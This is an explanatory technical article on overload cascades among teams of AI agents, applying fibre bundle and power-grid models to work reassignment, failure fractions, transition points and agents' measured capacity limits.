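# Cascades of overload among AI agents: when an average failure estimate can bound the risk

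## How one agent's failure can overload the rest

A cascade of overload is a chain of failures in which each unit that stops working leaves its work to others, and the extra work makes some of those stop too. Power grids, server farms, ropes and yarns can fail this way, and so can groups of AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a large language model plus the software that lets it run in a loop of planning a step, acting on some outside system and observing the result. Two or more agents whose behaviour can depend on one another form a multi-agent system. For example, a company might run forty agents on insurance claims, with a dispatcher that reassigns the files of any agent that stops responding. This keeps the service going after one failure, but the reassigned files can also overload the other agents, and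 the failures can spread to all forty.

The word "cascade" has another use in this field. Reid and colleagues use "cascading reliability failure" to describe a wrong output that the next agent accepts as valid input and passes on. In an overload cascade, the agents have too much to do, though every output may be correct.

Web servers are the most familiar case. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from the company's guidance on running reliable services, describes a cluster of machines that handles 1,000 requests a second. When a second cluster fails, the first receives 1,200. Its machines run out of memory or processor time, and they crash or miss their deadlines, so the cluster completes well under 1,000 requests a second. If an automatic controller then sends the traffic elsewhere, the next cluster faces the same problem, and the sequence can take a couple of minutes. Google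 ranks overload as the most common cause of cascading failures.

An agent's load is the work it carries, in units such as tasks or requests per hour. Its capacity is the load above which it fails, which papers on cascades usually call its threshold, and its spare capacity is its capacity minus its present load. A redistribution rule sets how much of a failed agent's work each other agent receives. Under equal sharing, all survivors split the work evenly. Under local sharing, only the failed agent's neighbours, the agents directly linked to it, receive the work. The failure fraction, written X, is the share of agents that have failed when the cascade stops. In most of the models, failed agents do not recover.

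### Five agents

For example, five agents might each carry 10 tasks an hour and have capacities of 11, 12, 14, 18 and 30. If the agent with capacity 11 fails for an outside reason, such as an expired password, the other four share its work equally.

| Agents still working | Load on each (tasks per hour) | Next to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5 | the agent with capacity 12 |
| 3 | 16.7 | the agent with capacity 14 |
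| 2 | 25 | the agent with capacity 18 |
| 1 | 50 | the agent with capacity 30 |

All five fail, so X is 100%. If the second capacity were 13 instead of 12, every survivor could carry 12.5 tasks, so the cascade would stop after the same first failure and X would be 20%.

The collapse happened because equal sharing assigned 12.5 tasks an hour to an agent that could handle only 12. The four agents left after the first failure had enough total capacity, since together they could handle 74 tasks an hour and there were only 50. Sending all ten of the failed agent's tasks to the agent with capacity 30 would have raised its load to 20 and left the other agents' loads unchanged.

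Starting load matters as much as capacity. With the original capacities, if each agent starts at 9.6 tasks an hour instead of 10, the survivors carry exactly 12 each after the first failure, and no other agent fails. If they start at 9.7, all five fail. Cascade theory uses the term "transition" for a point where a small change in load or capacity turns a limited cascade into a very large one.

A transition makes the size of the initial shock a poor guide to the size of the loss. *How big is too big?* (Tessone, Garas and colleagues, 2012) studied a model in which each failing agent splits its load among a fixed number of neighbours. Making the outside shock 10 to 50 percent bigger or smaller changed the result only slightly. The shape of the network, the agents' safety margins and the spread of their capacities mattered much more. Under critical conditions, a small random internal fluctuation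 was enough to bring down the whole system.

### From yarn to power grids

This arithmetic comes from textile research. In 1926 Frederick Thomas Peirce, of the British Cotton Industry Research Association, proposed what physicists now call the fibre bundle model. Many parallel fibres share a load, each with its own breaking strength, and when one snaps the rest take over its share. Da Silveira explains in *An Introduction to Breakdown Phenomena in Disordered Systems* that Peirce had in mind a practical test in which testers stretched a hank of yarn between two hooks until it broke. Henry Daniels, who worked for the wool industry's research association, analysed the model in detail in 1945.

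Physicists took up the fibre bundle model only after a 1989 paper by Sornette, according to *Introduction to Critical Phenomena through the Fiber Bundle Model of Fracture* (2018). They were interested in the transition at a critical pull per fibre, above which the breaks no longer stay limited and the entire bundle fails.

Equal sharing remains central to this work largely because it is tractable. Lehmann and Bernasconi (2009), in *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation*, note that fibre bundle models have analytical solutions only when the surviving fibres share a broken fibre's load equally. Under local sharing, strain concentrates around each break and the breaks cluster, so researchers have mostly had to simulate these models.

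Yağan (2015), in *Robustness of power systems under a democratic fiber bundle-like model*, applied the idea to transmission lines. Each line's capacity is its initial flow plus a fixed percentage, and the surviving lines divide the flow of a failed one equally. Real current does not divide equally, but Yağan relies on an earlier argument by Pahwa and colleagues that the assumption is reasonable on average because a line failure shifts flows over long distances. If every line starts with the same flow and can carry 25% more, losing fewer than a fifth of the lines causes no further failures. If more than a fifth fail, each survivor must carry over 1.25 times its original flow, and every line fails. Yağan proves that, for a given average load, identical lines withstand the largest initial loss. However, they have no secondary failures before the critical point that could warn an operator.

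Researchers extended this work to finance after the 2008 crisis. *Systemic Risk in a Unifying Framework for Cascading Processes on Networks* (Lorenz, Battiston and Schweitzer, 2009) describes fibre bundles, power grids and chains of bankruptcies in one framework, in which a unit fails once the stress on it reaches its threshold. These systems differ in how much load a failed unit passes on. A broken fibre passes on its whole load, while in some bankruptcy models a firm passes on only the debts it cannot pay, and cascades in those models are generally much smaller. A crashed agent is like a broken fibre because it drops all the work it was doing.

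İrsoy and Yağan (2026), in *Overload-Based Cascades in Multiplex Flow Networks with Partial Functionality*, list cloud data centres among the systems they have in mind, and consider servers that run AI models alongside memory-heavy data services. They regard equal sharing of load as a fair description where location and network structure do not strongly limit where work can move. In principle, a central dispatcher for software agents comes close to meeting this condition. However, these models have not been fitted to agent deployments.

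### What a mean-field estimate leaves open

A mean-field estimate is the fraction of agents that would fail if every surviving agent carried the average load and the population were infinite. The calculation starts with the fraction that would fail at the current load. It then spreads their work over the remaining agents, recalculates the fraction at the higher load, and repeats these steps until the fraction stops changing.

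Da Silveira describes the method as relying on averages and ignoring fluctuations, and with them any notion of locality. The example is a boarding gate, where impatient passengers join the queue before the airline calls their row, and a longer queue prompts more of them to stand up. Every passenger can see the whole queue, so ignoring where each one sits does no harm. Assuming infinitely many passengers is riskier, because a flight has only a few dozen or a few hundred, and the first group called may not be typical of the rest.

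If agents share load equally and all start with the same load, every survivor carries the average load. *Scaling laws of failure dynamics on complex networks* (2023) identifies equal sharing with the mean-field limit for that reason. The limit also assumes an infinite population, in which the exact proportion of weak agents is known in advance. In a group of five, that proportion is uncertain because a single agent's capacity can come out at 12 or at 13.

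Suppose those two cases, one in which all five agents fail and one in which only one does, are equally likely. The average loss is then 60%, or three agents. Neither case involves losing exactly three, so an operator who planned for that loss would always have planned for the wrong number.

Lorenz and colleagues raise the same problem about their own results. For one of their models, in which each failure adds a predetermined load to its neighbours, the mean-field calculation gives a failure fraction of around 0.25 over a range of conditions. That estimate could mean that a quarter of the system fails every time, or that the whole system fails one time in four and nothing fails otherwise.

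Their simulations are fairly reassuring, because the outcome varied little from run to run as long as the units' initial margins were not strongly correlated and the network did not form tight clusters. They expected large variation near the transition, and left a full check to later work. For contrast, they cite the voter model, in which each unit copies the state of a randomly chosen neighbour. In 100 runs that start with 30% of units failed, about 30 end with every unit failed and about 70 with none, so the average is almost no help in predicting any single run.

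Nine years later Schweitzer, one of the three, co-wrote a paper with a much less reassuring answer. In *Explicit size distributions of failure cascades redefine systemic risk on finite networks*, Burkholz, Herrmann and Schweitzer (2018) calculated the full distribution of cascade sizes for finite systems instead of the average for infinite ones. They found that the average "does not even need to be a likely outcome", even at some distance from the transition. In the fibre bundle model with equal sharing, the likely results were a small cascade or a total breakdown, as in the five-agent example, but on a larger scale.

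### Systemic risk and three meanings of "bound"

Writers on cascades use "systemic risk" for two different quantities. Lorenz and colleagues note that the term has no agreed formal definition and usually means the risk that a whole system of interacting agents fails, but they measure it by the failure fraction, as do Tessone and colleagues. Burkholz and colleagues define it as the risk that a large fraction fails. Suppose the fatal capacity of 12 occurs one time in twenty instead of one time in two. The average failure fraction drops to 24%, a loss of about one agent, which looks manageable, but there is still a 5% chance of losing all five. For an operator who has to keep a service running, systemic risk is the probability of losing a large share of the system.

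An operator has to decide what size of cascade counts as "large" before asking for any bound, because the research does not provide a standard threshold. Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, found no consensus on how far a network must shrink before it counts as broken up. Common cut-offs for the largest surviving piece range from 1% to 80% of the network's original size, and the choice depends on the application.

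Bounding the risk means setting a limit that the loss will not exceed. Such a limit can take three forms, the weakest of which is a limit on the average loss. In the evenly split example, the average loss is at most 60%, but that limit still allows total collapse half the time.

A limit can also hold with a stated probability, such as "with 95% probability, no more than a fifth of the agents fail". This form treats systemic risk as a probability, but a useful limit can be hard to establish. If collapse happens half the time, the only limit that holds with 95% probability is 100%, which rules out nothing. If collapse happens one time in twenty, the 95% limit falls to 20%, but it doesn't restrict how many agents fail in the remaining 5% of cases.

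A worst-case limit holds under stated conditions, regardless of how likely failures are. Google's capacity planning uses this kind of limit. If each cluster breaks at 5,000 requests a second and peak demand is 19,000, four clusters can carry the peak, so the planner runs six. Any two can then fail and the remaining four will carry 4,750 each, provided the load spreads evenly. A third failure would put 6,333 on each remaining cluster, more than it can handle. Google warns that if major parts of the infrastructure are lost, no amount of capacity planning may be enough.

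Financial regulators have long separated expected harm from worst-case stress, and Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, do the same for fleets of AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Between these two measures they use expected shortfall, which is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases. For example, it can measure how bad losses are in the 5% of cases beyond a 95% limit.

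A limit on the average partly constrains the other two. If the average loss is 25%, total collapse can happen at most one time in four, because more frequent collapses would raise the average. The more pessimistic reading of the 0.25 estimate is therefore the worst case that an average of 0.25 allows. This conclusion requires the true average for the deployment in question. A mean-field estimate is the average for an infinite population, and a group of five or fifty agents may do worse on average.

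## Describing a deployment by its loads, capacities and rules for reassigning work

Before computing an average, an assessor has to write down what the units are, how to measure their load, what counts as a failure, and which units receive a failed unit's work. For the forty claims agents, the assessor might treat each agent as a unit, measure load in files per hour, count an agent as failed when it has not responded for five minutes, and record that a dispatcher splits its files evenly among the rest. Each choice affects the result. For example, counting both missed deadlines and crashes as failures, rather than crashes alone, lowers every agent's capacity.

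One deployment usually needs three of these descriptions, because work can move at three levels.

| Layer | Unit | Load | Failure | Who receives the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | a machine or cluster running a model | requests per second and the length of each | it crashes or misses its deadlines | the servers that a load balancer picks |
| Team | an agent | tasks per hour | it stops, or its work becomes so late or poor that the operator removes it | teammates, chosen by a dispatcher or by the agent's own routing rule |
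| Providers | a company that sells access to a model | requests from all its customers | it has an outage or refuses requests | each customer's chosen fallback |

Counting requests doesn't fully measure the load on a server. *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026) timed language models as their input grew to 15,000 words, and found that processing time rose non-linearly as memory access became the bottleneck. A server that is reassigned a hundred long documents therefore has far more work to do than one that is reassigned a hundred short questions. İrsoy and Yağan (2025), in *Analysis and Optimization of Robustness in Multiplex Flow Networks Against Cascading Failures*, handle this by giving each unit two loads, such as processing and memory, and a capacity for each. In one version the loads are independent, and in another each load also uses up part of the capacity for the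 other. In both versions, a unit that exceeds either capacity fails completely, and both of its loads move to other units.

*DEALS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for agent teams that already contains most of the description. Each agent keeps queues of tasks and works on a limited number at once. It forwards a task to a linked neighbour if that neighbour has a sufficiently shorter backlog, a better record on that type of task, or some combination of the two. An agent at its limit keeps working while extra tasks wait in the queue, so the limit is not a capacity in the sense used in cascade theory. An assessor would have to add a failure condition, such as a queue so long that new tasks miss their deadline. The routing rule is also quite different from equal sharing, because only neighbours receive work and a good record can attract tasks to an agent that already has the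 longer queue.

The provider layer is the hardest to describe. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can set the redistribution rule for its own team. But when thousands of customers leave a failed provider, each follows its own fallback setting, and none can see how much spare capacity the next provider has.

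### What a failed unit passes on

Lorenz and colleagues sort cascade models into three classes according to what a failure does to the other units. Take an agent with a capacity of 12 tasks an hour that receives 15:

- **Load redistribution:** the agent stops, and all 15 tasks move to others.
- **Overload redistribution:** the agent keeps doing 12 and passes on the other 3.
- **Constant load:** the failure adds a burden of predetermined size, however much the agent was carrying. For example, each teammate might have to spend half an hour on checks after any failure.

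Handing a crashed agent's task queue to other agents is load redistribution. If an agent keeps working and turns away only the tasks above its limit, that is overload redistribution. In the mean-field calculations of Lorenz and colleagues, overload redistribution can cause complete breakdown only if the average unit starts with no margin.

The same software can belong to both classes. An agent might reject extra tasks for an hour, run out of memory anyway, and crash with a full queue. It is prudent to assume that the whole load will move unless a load test has shown that the rejection mechanism holds.

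The spread of a wrong answer is closer to the constant-load class. Lorenz and colleagues place Granovetter's model of riots in this class. In that model, each person joins once the share of people already rioting passes a personal threshold. An agent behaves similarly if it accepts a claim once enough of the agents it works with have repeated it, regardless of how much work those agents had to do.

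### Overload compared with spreading errors

Most writing on cascades among AI agents is about wrong answers passed from one agent to another. In a typical example from *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. A purchasing agent then orders materials for the larger number, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, uses "cascade" in the same sense.

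Some of this work also applies to overload. Both processes have thresholds and are self-reinforcing, and the outcome of each depends on which agents are linked. A similar calculation can estimate the average share of agents affected.

Reassigned work differs from a spreading error mainly in that it is divided among the agents that receive it. If an agent with ten tasks fails and five others split them evenly, each gets two. If the same agent sends a wrong answer to five others, each gets the whole error. Lorenz and colleagues make this distinction between infections, which one carrier can pass to any number of others, and processes that conserve the total stress.

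They illustrate the effect of dilution with a network of nine units in which the best-connected unit fails first. If each unit responds to the share of its neighbours that have failed, as in the riot model, all nine fail. If the failed unit's fixed burden is instead split among its neighbours, no other unit fails, because each of its many neighbours takes on only a small part.

Advice about team structure may therefore not transfer from one kind of failure to the other. The medical survey cites a test in which teams that worked from a shared pool were the most vulnerable to spreading errors, while decentralised teams absorbed them locally. Under overload, a shared pool helps by spreading a failed agent's work as thinly as possible. The remedies differ too. Adding an agent gives an overloaded team more capacity, but in a team that is spreading an error it may only add another agent that reads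 the error. Checking answers helps against errors but adds work for the agents that do it.

The two kinds of cascade can also trigger each other. In another hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, an agent managing a power grid reports that a damaged substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. A second agent takes this to mean it has been repaired and tells the public to use power normally, and the surge in demand overloads the substation.

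### Do agents have sharp capacities?

A sharp capacity is a fair description of a server that runs out of memory. The evidence on whether agents have one is mixed, and most of it comes from tests of single agents running models that newer ones have surpassed.

The best evidence for a sharp limit comes from *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026). Song and Cai tested agents in three simulated settings: a puzzle about moving objects between rooms, a maze of locked doors, and a chain of software tools. They varied how many things the agent had to track (5, 10, 20 or 40) and how strongly its actions depended on them, with 100 runs per combination in the main grid. In the puzzle, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with 5 things to track, less often with 10, and never with 20 or more.

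A finer scan put the limit at about 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 for GPT-4o, 19 for GPT-4o mini and 10 for Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o mini had a higher limit than GPT-4o despite being the smaller model, so a model's general strength is a poor substitute for measuring its capacity.

Song and Cai chose the puzzle for their main experiments after a pilot that required, among other things, a drop in success of at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring levels of difficulty. Their results therefore show that sharp limits exist, but not how common they are. The "load" in these experiments is the number of things to track within one task. If an agent starts each task with a clean context (the text the model works from), ten extra tasks lengthen its queue without making any of them harder. If it keeps all its tasks in one context, the things to track add up, and a limit like this one could matter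 a great deal.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tests a situation closer to that of an agent with too many files. The 16 models tested received between 2 and 2,000 simple items in a single prompt, such as reviews to classify and count. The test used only items that all the models being compared could handle individually. Performance fell slightly at around 20 to 100 items, dropped noticeably above 200, and was below 20% at 2,000.

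Some of that steepness comes from the scoring, because an answer counted as correct only if the final total was exactly right. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) explains that multiplying many numbers slightly below 1 gives a result close to zero. An agent that handles each item correctly 99% of the time will get a batch of 10 entirely right 90% of the time, a batch of 100 only 37% of the time, and a batch of 200 only 13%. Its accuracy per item is the same at every batch size, so it appears to have a capacity only if the assessor counts failed batches rather than failed items.

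Scoring does not explain the whole decline, though. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) measured the share of individual instructions that models followed, so the probabilities of following each one were not multiplied together. All three models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. With twenty instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. GPT-5-mini came closest to having a threshold, falling from 85% at five instructions to 26% at sixteen. Gemini declined from the start, with no obvious threshold.

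In earlier results, how performance declines as instructions are added also differs by model. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews the IFScale test, which asked models to follow up to 500 instructions at once. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a critical number of instructions and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 declined linearly, and GPT-4o declined exponentially.

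Kutomanov's own experiment shows how to state a capacity when performance doesn't drop suddenly as load increases. The task was to copy out random text while applying a list of word-replacement rules, and a program checked every word. Over 2,958 requests, GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19. A capacity therefore applies only to a particular quality level and mix of work, and an assessor has to record both. The figures are provisional because a follow-up, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), revises the capacity estimates.

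Researchers also disagree about which kind of load degrades performance. Chen and colleagues found that the number of items mattered more than the length of the text. Adding irrelevant sentences that more than doubled the length of each item made little difference. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that length alone lowers performance, even when the model can retrieve everything it needs. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) instead attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps, and found that cutting the context made the decline steeper.

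Taking over ten files can add items, text and steps to an agent's load at the same time, so the most useful test is to give an agent ten extra realistic files and see how it performs. An assessor doesn't need to settle which of the three limits the agent's capacity.

### Agents that get worse without stopping

An overloaded agent may carry on and produce bad work. Chen and colleagues ran a version of their test that asked for an answer on every item. The model left items out in 171 of 4,620 runs, and it suggested splitting the work into smaller batches in only 27 of those 171. Song and Cai compared what their agents had recorded about the simulated world with its true state. In 71 to 78% of the failed runs they analysed, the record went wrong before the agent took its first invalid action, typically two steps earlier.

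A dispatcher that monitors only crashes will not detect an agent whose accuracy falls under load. It will leave the agent's tasks where they are and may send it more. The routing rule in DEALS, for instance, uses success rates that Huang and colleagues fixed after a warm-up period, so an agent's score would not change if its accuracy later fell. The failure fraction would stay at zero while the team produced more and more wrong answers.

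One solution is to define failure by the quality of an agent's work. The operator might spot-check each agent and remove any with an error rate above 5%. An agent's capacity is then the highest load at which it stays within that limit. If this load varies between trials, the assessor can record the probability of failure at each load instead of a single capacity.

Removing an agent for poor quality moves its whole load to the others. If an agent does 15 tasks an hour and gets two wrong, removing it gives its teammates 15 more tasks an hour. A strict quality limit therefore reduces wrong answers but makes an overload cascade more likely. Leaving the agent in place can also add work, because someone may have to redo the two bad tasks. An assessor should run the calculation with both a strict and a lenient limit.

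### Divided, dropped and duplicated work

The redistribution rule also has to state how much work the other agents receive for each task a failed agent was carrying. If they divide its ten tasks among themselves, they receive ten in total. They receive fewer if the system drops any tasks, and more if it duplicates any.

Lorenz and colleagues found that dropping work does not consistently make a cascade smaller. They compared a version of their model in which failed units still pass load to more distant ones with a version in which the links break and load with nowhere to go disappears. The first version sometimes had the smaller cascade, because more units shared the load.

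Duplication often comes from retries. A program sends a request, times out and sends it again while the first copy is still in the queue, so the server has to handle both. Agents can also duplicate work when two of them pick up the same abandoned task. Reid and colleagues list duplicated workload among the results of agents failing to keep track of what other agents know and intend.

A simulation from outside AI shows how much this can matter. *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (Heidari, 2026) studies power projects waiting to connect to the American grid. When one project withdraws, its share of the cost of grid upgrades falls on others, which may then withdraw too. Heidari modelled 500 randomly linked projects, each with a cost burden and a limit on the burden it could bear. When a project withdrew, each remaining neighbour took on an extra burden equal to 8% of the withdrawn project's,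 regardless of how many neighbours there were.

With an average of 10 neighbours, a withdrawal added about 0.8 times the burden it removed. An initial shock that took out 10% of projects led to a total loss of 15.3%. With 20 neighbours, each withdrawal added 1.6 times what it removed, and the same shock led to a loss of 97.7%.

The 20-neighbour system was unstable even without a shock, because about 1% of projects started above their limits. The mean loss was 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 18.7%. The outcomes fell into two clusters, one with almost no failures and one close to total collapse.

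Heidari then divided the 8% among all the neighbours instead of giving 8% to each. The loss after a 10% shock fell from 97.7% to 11.1%, and the transition disappeared. This comparison overstates the benefit of dividing work, because the second rule passes on only 8% of a failed project's burden and drops the rest. But Heidari also reports that the transition does not occur when the full burden is shared out proportionally. The projects in this model had plenty of room, with average limits about two-thirds above their average starting burdens. The weakest of the five agents sharing 50 tasks had much less room, and all five failed even though no task was duplicated.

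Heidari attributes the collapse to stylised accounting and does not present it as a forecast for the grid, where the total cost of upgrades does not multiply in this way. But software can easily multiply work. If a dispatcher sends each abandoned task to three agents and keeps the first answer, an agent that fails with ten tasks adds thirty to its teammates' loads, unless the dispatcher cancels the spare copies in time.

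The receiving agent may also find a task easier or harder than the original agent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compared agents that continued a bookkeeping job with its full history against agents that took over from a written note. On most kinds of step, agents with the full history failed 5.2% of the time and those with a note failed between 1.8% and 3.2% of the time, probably in part because they had less text to process. Fee calculations were different because each result depended on information carried forward from earlier steps. When the job was split between agents, the failure rate on these calculations rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth, although the load stayed constant. An assessor who counts every transferred task as one unit of load should therefore use a few real handovers to check how much work the receiving agent has to do.

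## Computing the average failure fraction

Once an assessor has recorded the loads, the capacities and the redistribution rule, a single equation gives the mean-field estimate for equal sharing. Suppose N agents each start with load L, so the total work is N × L. When a fraction X of the agents has failed, the remaining N × (1 − X) agents have to do all of it, and the load on each is

L / (1 − X)

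If half of the agents have failed, for example, each survivor carries 2L.

Let F(x) be the share of agents whose capacity is at most x. A load of L / (1 − X) is then too much for a share F(L / (1 − X)) of the original group. As long as that share is larger than X, some of the agents still working have too much to do, so they fail and the load rises again. The cascade stops when the two are equal:

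X = F(L / (1 − X))

We can solve the equation by iterating from X = 0. A share F(L) of the agents fails at once, because they cannot handle even their starting load. Putting that share into the right-hand side gives the share that has failed after the first redistribution, and repeating the step gives the share after each later round. X never falls from one round to the next, because more failures mean a higher load on each survivor, and a higher load never overloads fewer agents. X also cannot exceed 1, so it must converge, as Lorenz and colleagues point out. If the equation has several solutions, the cascade stops at the smallest, because it starts from zero and reaches that one first.

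*Cascades in interdependent flow networks* (Scala, De Sanctis Lucentini and colleagues, 2015) sets out the same calculation as a short algorithm. An assessor who knows every agent's capacity can run the algorithm on those capacities, as in the five-agent example, and get the exact answer for that team. The equation is for the more usual case, where the assessor knows only the proportion of agents with each capacity.

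### Capacities spread evenly from 0 to 1

Pradhan, Hansen and Chakrabarti (2008), in *Failure Processes in Elastic Fiber Bundles*, solve the equation exactly for capacities spread evenly from 0 to 1. A fifth of the agents then have a capacity below 0.2, half have one below 0.5, and in general F(x) = x. The equation becomes X = L / (1 − X), or X × (1 − X) = L, and the smaller solution of this quadratic is

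X = (1 − √(1 − 4L)) / 2

With L = 0.20, the successive values of X are 0.20, 0.25, 0.267 and 0.273, and they settle at 0.276.

| Starting load L | Share that fails at once | Final failure fraction X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| above 0.25 | L | 1.00 |

The product X × (1 − X) is never more than 0.25, so at any higher starting load the cascade continues until every agent fails. If the strongest agent could handle 60 files an hour, the transition would come at 15 files an hour per agent, half the average capacity.

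Pradhan and colleagues chose this spread because it keeps the algebra simple. Some of the agents have almost no capacity, and at L = 0.20 a fifth of them fail before they receive any work from other agents. No sensible operator would deploy such a team, so the numbers in the table illustrate the method and are not typical values.

For other spreads, the transition is easy to find without iteration. If every survivor carries a load x, only a share 1 − F(x) of the agents can survive, so the group handles x × (1 − F(x)) per original agent. The largest value of this product over all x is the highest starting load the group can bear.

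Pradhan and colleagues work out two cases in which capacities range from 0.15 to 0.75. The transition comes at a starting load of 0.34 when strong agents are more common and at 0.17 when weak agents are more common. An assessor who knows only the weakest and strongest capacities could therefore misjudge the transition load by a factor of two.

### The feedback slope

The feedback slope is the number of further failures that one more failure directly causes, on average. When one more agent fails, the N × (1 − X) survivors split its load of L / (1 − X), so the load on each goes up by L / (N × (1 − X)²). How many of them this overloads depends on how many have a capacity just above their present load. If f is the density of capacities at that point, meaning that N × f agents have a capacity within each unit of load, then

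feedback slope = f × L / (1 − X)²

The slope is the average number of further failures that one extra failure directly causes. When capacities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density f is 1, and the slope is 0.25 at L = 0.16, 0.38 at L = 0.20, 0.67 at L = 0.24, and exactly 1 at the transition. The further failures cause others in turn, so one extra failure among the survivors leads to an average of 1 / (1 − slope) failures, including itself. This total is about 1.6 at L = 0.20 and 3 at L = 0.24, and it has no limit when the slope is 1.

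Cascades also get slower near the transition. At L = 0.25, Pradhan and colleagues' formula puts the failure fraction at 45% after nine rounds of redistribution and 49.5% after 99. At L = 0.252, just above the transition, every agent fails, but this takes 34 rounds. Around the halfway point, only about 0.4% of the agents fail in each round. An operator could easily mistake this slowdown for the end of the cascade, but the failures then speed up again.

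### When failed agents pass on less, or a fixed amount

The same method works for overload redistribution and constant load, the other two classes that Lorenz and colleagues describe. Only the formula for the load on each survivor changes, and X is again the smallest solution of X = F(load on each survivor).

| What a failed agent passes on | Load on each survivor |
|---|---|
| Its whole load | L / (1 − X) |
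| Only the load above its capacity | (L − X × C) / (1 − X), where C is the average capacity of the failed agents |
| A fixed burden | L + b × X, where b is the total burden from one failure |

X is much lower when agents pass on only their excess load. With capacities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the solution is X = 1 − √(1 − 2L). At L = 0.24 this gives 0.28 instead of 0.40, and X reaches 1 only when L is 0.5, the average capacity. Failure is also less severe here, since a "failed" agent keeps working at its limit.

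Lorenz and colleagues compared the classes for normally distributed capacities, meaning that most agents are near the average and few are far from it. One of their cases has a starting load of 0.25 and an average capacity of 0.45, so the average agent has plenty of room. Solving the three equations for that case, with b = 1, gives these failure fractions:

| Standard deviation of capacity | Whole load | Excess only | Fixed burden |
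|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 3% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 56% | 87% |
| 1.00 | 53% | 69% | 69% |

In the column for whole loads, a medium spread of capacities is more dangerous than a small or a large one. With a small spread, hardly any agent is weak enough to fail. With a medium spread, enough weak agents fail to overload the average ones. With a very large spread, many agents fail, but some of the rest are strong enough to carry everything.

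The first half of this finding is more useful than the second. A standard deviation of 1.00 implies that about a third of the agents have a capacity below zero, which is impossible, and that 42% fail before receiving any extra work. This also explains why passing on only the excess looks worse than passing on everything in the last row. An agent with a capacity of −1 and a load of 0.25 has an "excess" of 1.25, which is five times the work it was doing. Raising the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.20 involves far fewer such agents, and it increases the loss from 15% to 100% without changing the average capacity.

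The fixed burden looks worst in most rows partly because it is large. With b = 1, each failure adds four times the load the agent was carrying. Lorenz and colleagues found that no class has the smallest losses under all conditions.

A system can also drop part of a failed unit's work. *Robustness of Flow Networks against Cascading Failures under Partial Load Redistribution* (Ozel, Sinopoli and Yağan, 2018) models an overloaded unit that passes on only some of its load, while the rest disappears. Dropping enough of the load can turn a sudden collapse into a gradual decline, but the share required may be large. In one example, where a few units carried very large loads and each had 70% spare capacity, dropping up to about 80% of the load did not change the final outcome.

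Scala and colleagues extend the equation to two systems that each pass part of their extra load to the other, as two agent teams might if each served as the other's overflow. Stronger coupling widened both the range of loads the pair could handle without either collapsing and the range in which both collapsed together. If the two systems were identical and equally busy, coupling did not move the transition to collapse, because neither had spare capacity that the other lacked.

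### Losing a fraction of the agents at once

As in the five-agent example, a cascade can also start with an outside event that has nothing to do with load. Suppose such an event removes a random fraction p of the agents. An agent is still working at the end only if it escapes the event and its capacity is above the final load, so

1 − X = (1 − p) × (1 − F(L / (1 − X)))

For the agents that escape, this is the same as raising the starting load from L to L / (1 − p), an equivalence that Ozel and colleagues also use. The group can therefore withstand losing at most a fraction 1 − L / L* of its agents, where L* is the starting load at the transition.

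With capacities spread evenly from 0 to 1, L* is 0.25. A group at L = 0.20 can lose up to 20% of its agents without total collapse, while a group at L = 0.24 can lose only 4%. If the group at L = 0.20 loses 10% of its agents, its final failure fraction rises from 0.28 to 0.40.

Yağan solved the problem for units with different starting loads and spare capacity proportional to load. Zhang and Yağan (2016), in *Optimizing the robustness of electrical power systems against cascading failures*, then allowed any combination of load and spare capacity. Take some amount of extra load, x. Only agents with more than x of spare capacity can accept it, and together they can do

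h(x) = (share of agents with spare capacity above x) × (x + the average starting load of those agents)

per agent that escaped the event. The work waiting for each of those agents is the average starting load divided by 1 − p. The cascade stops at the smallest x for which h(x) covers that work, and if no x is enough, every agent fails.

### Collapse with no smaller failures first

A group can collapse totally without a few extra failures first to warn the operator. Zhang and Yağan prove that this happens exactly when h(x) is largest at the x equal to the smallest spare capacity in the group. Up to that point, no agent fails from overload, and any extra load adds to the work the group does. Beyond it, the weakest agents fail. If the group loses more work through their failure than the survivors can take on, the survivors fail too.

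For example, suppose the forty claims agents have capacities spread evenly from 12 to 20 files an hour, with an average of 16, and each starts with 11. If three crash, the others carry 11.9 files each and none fails. If four crash, the others carry 12.2 each, which at first overloads only the very weakest. But the feedback slope is already about 1.5, so all forty fail.

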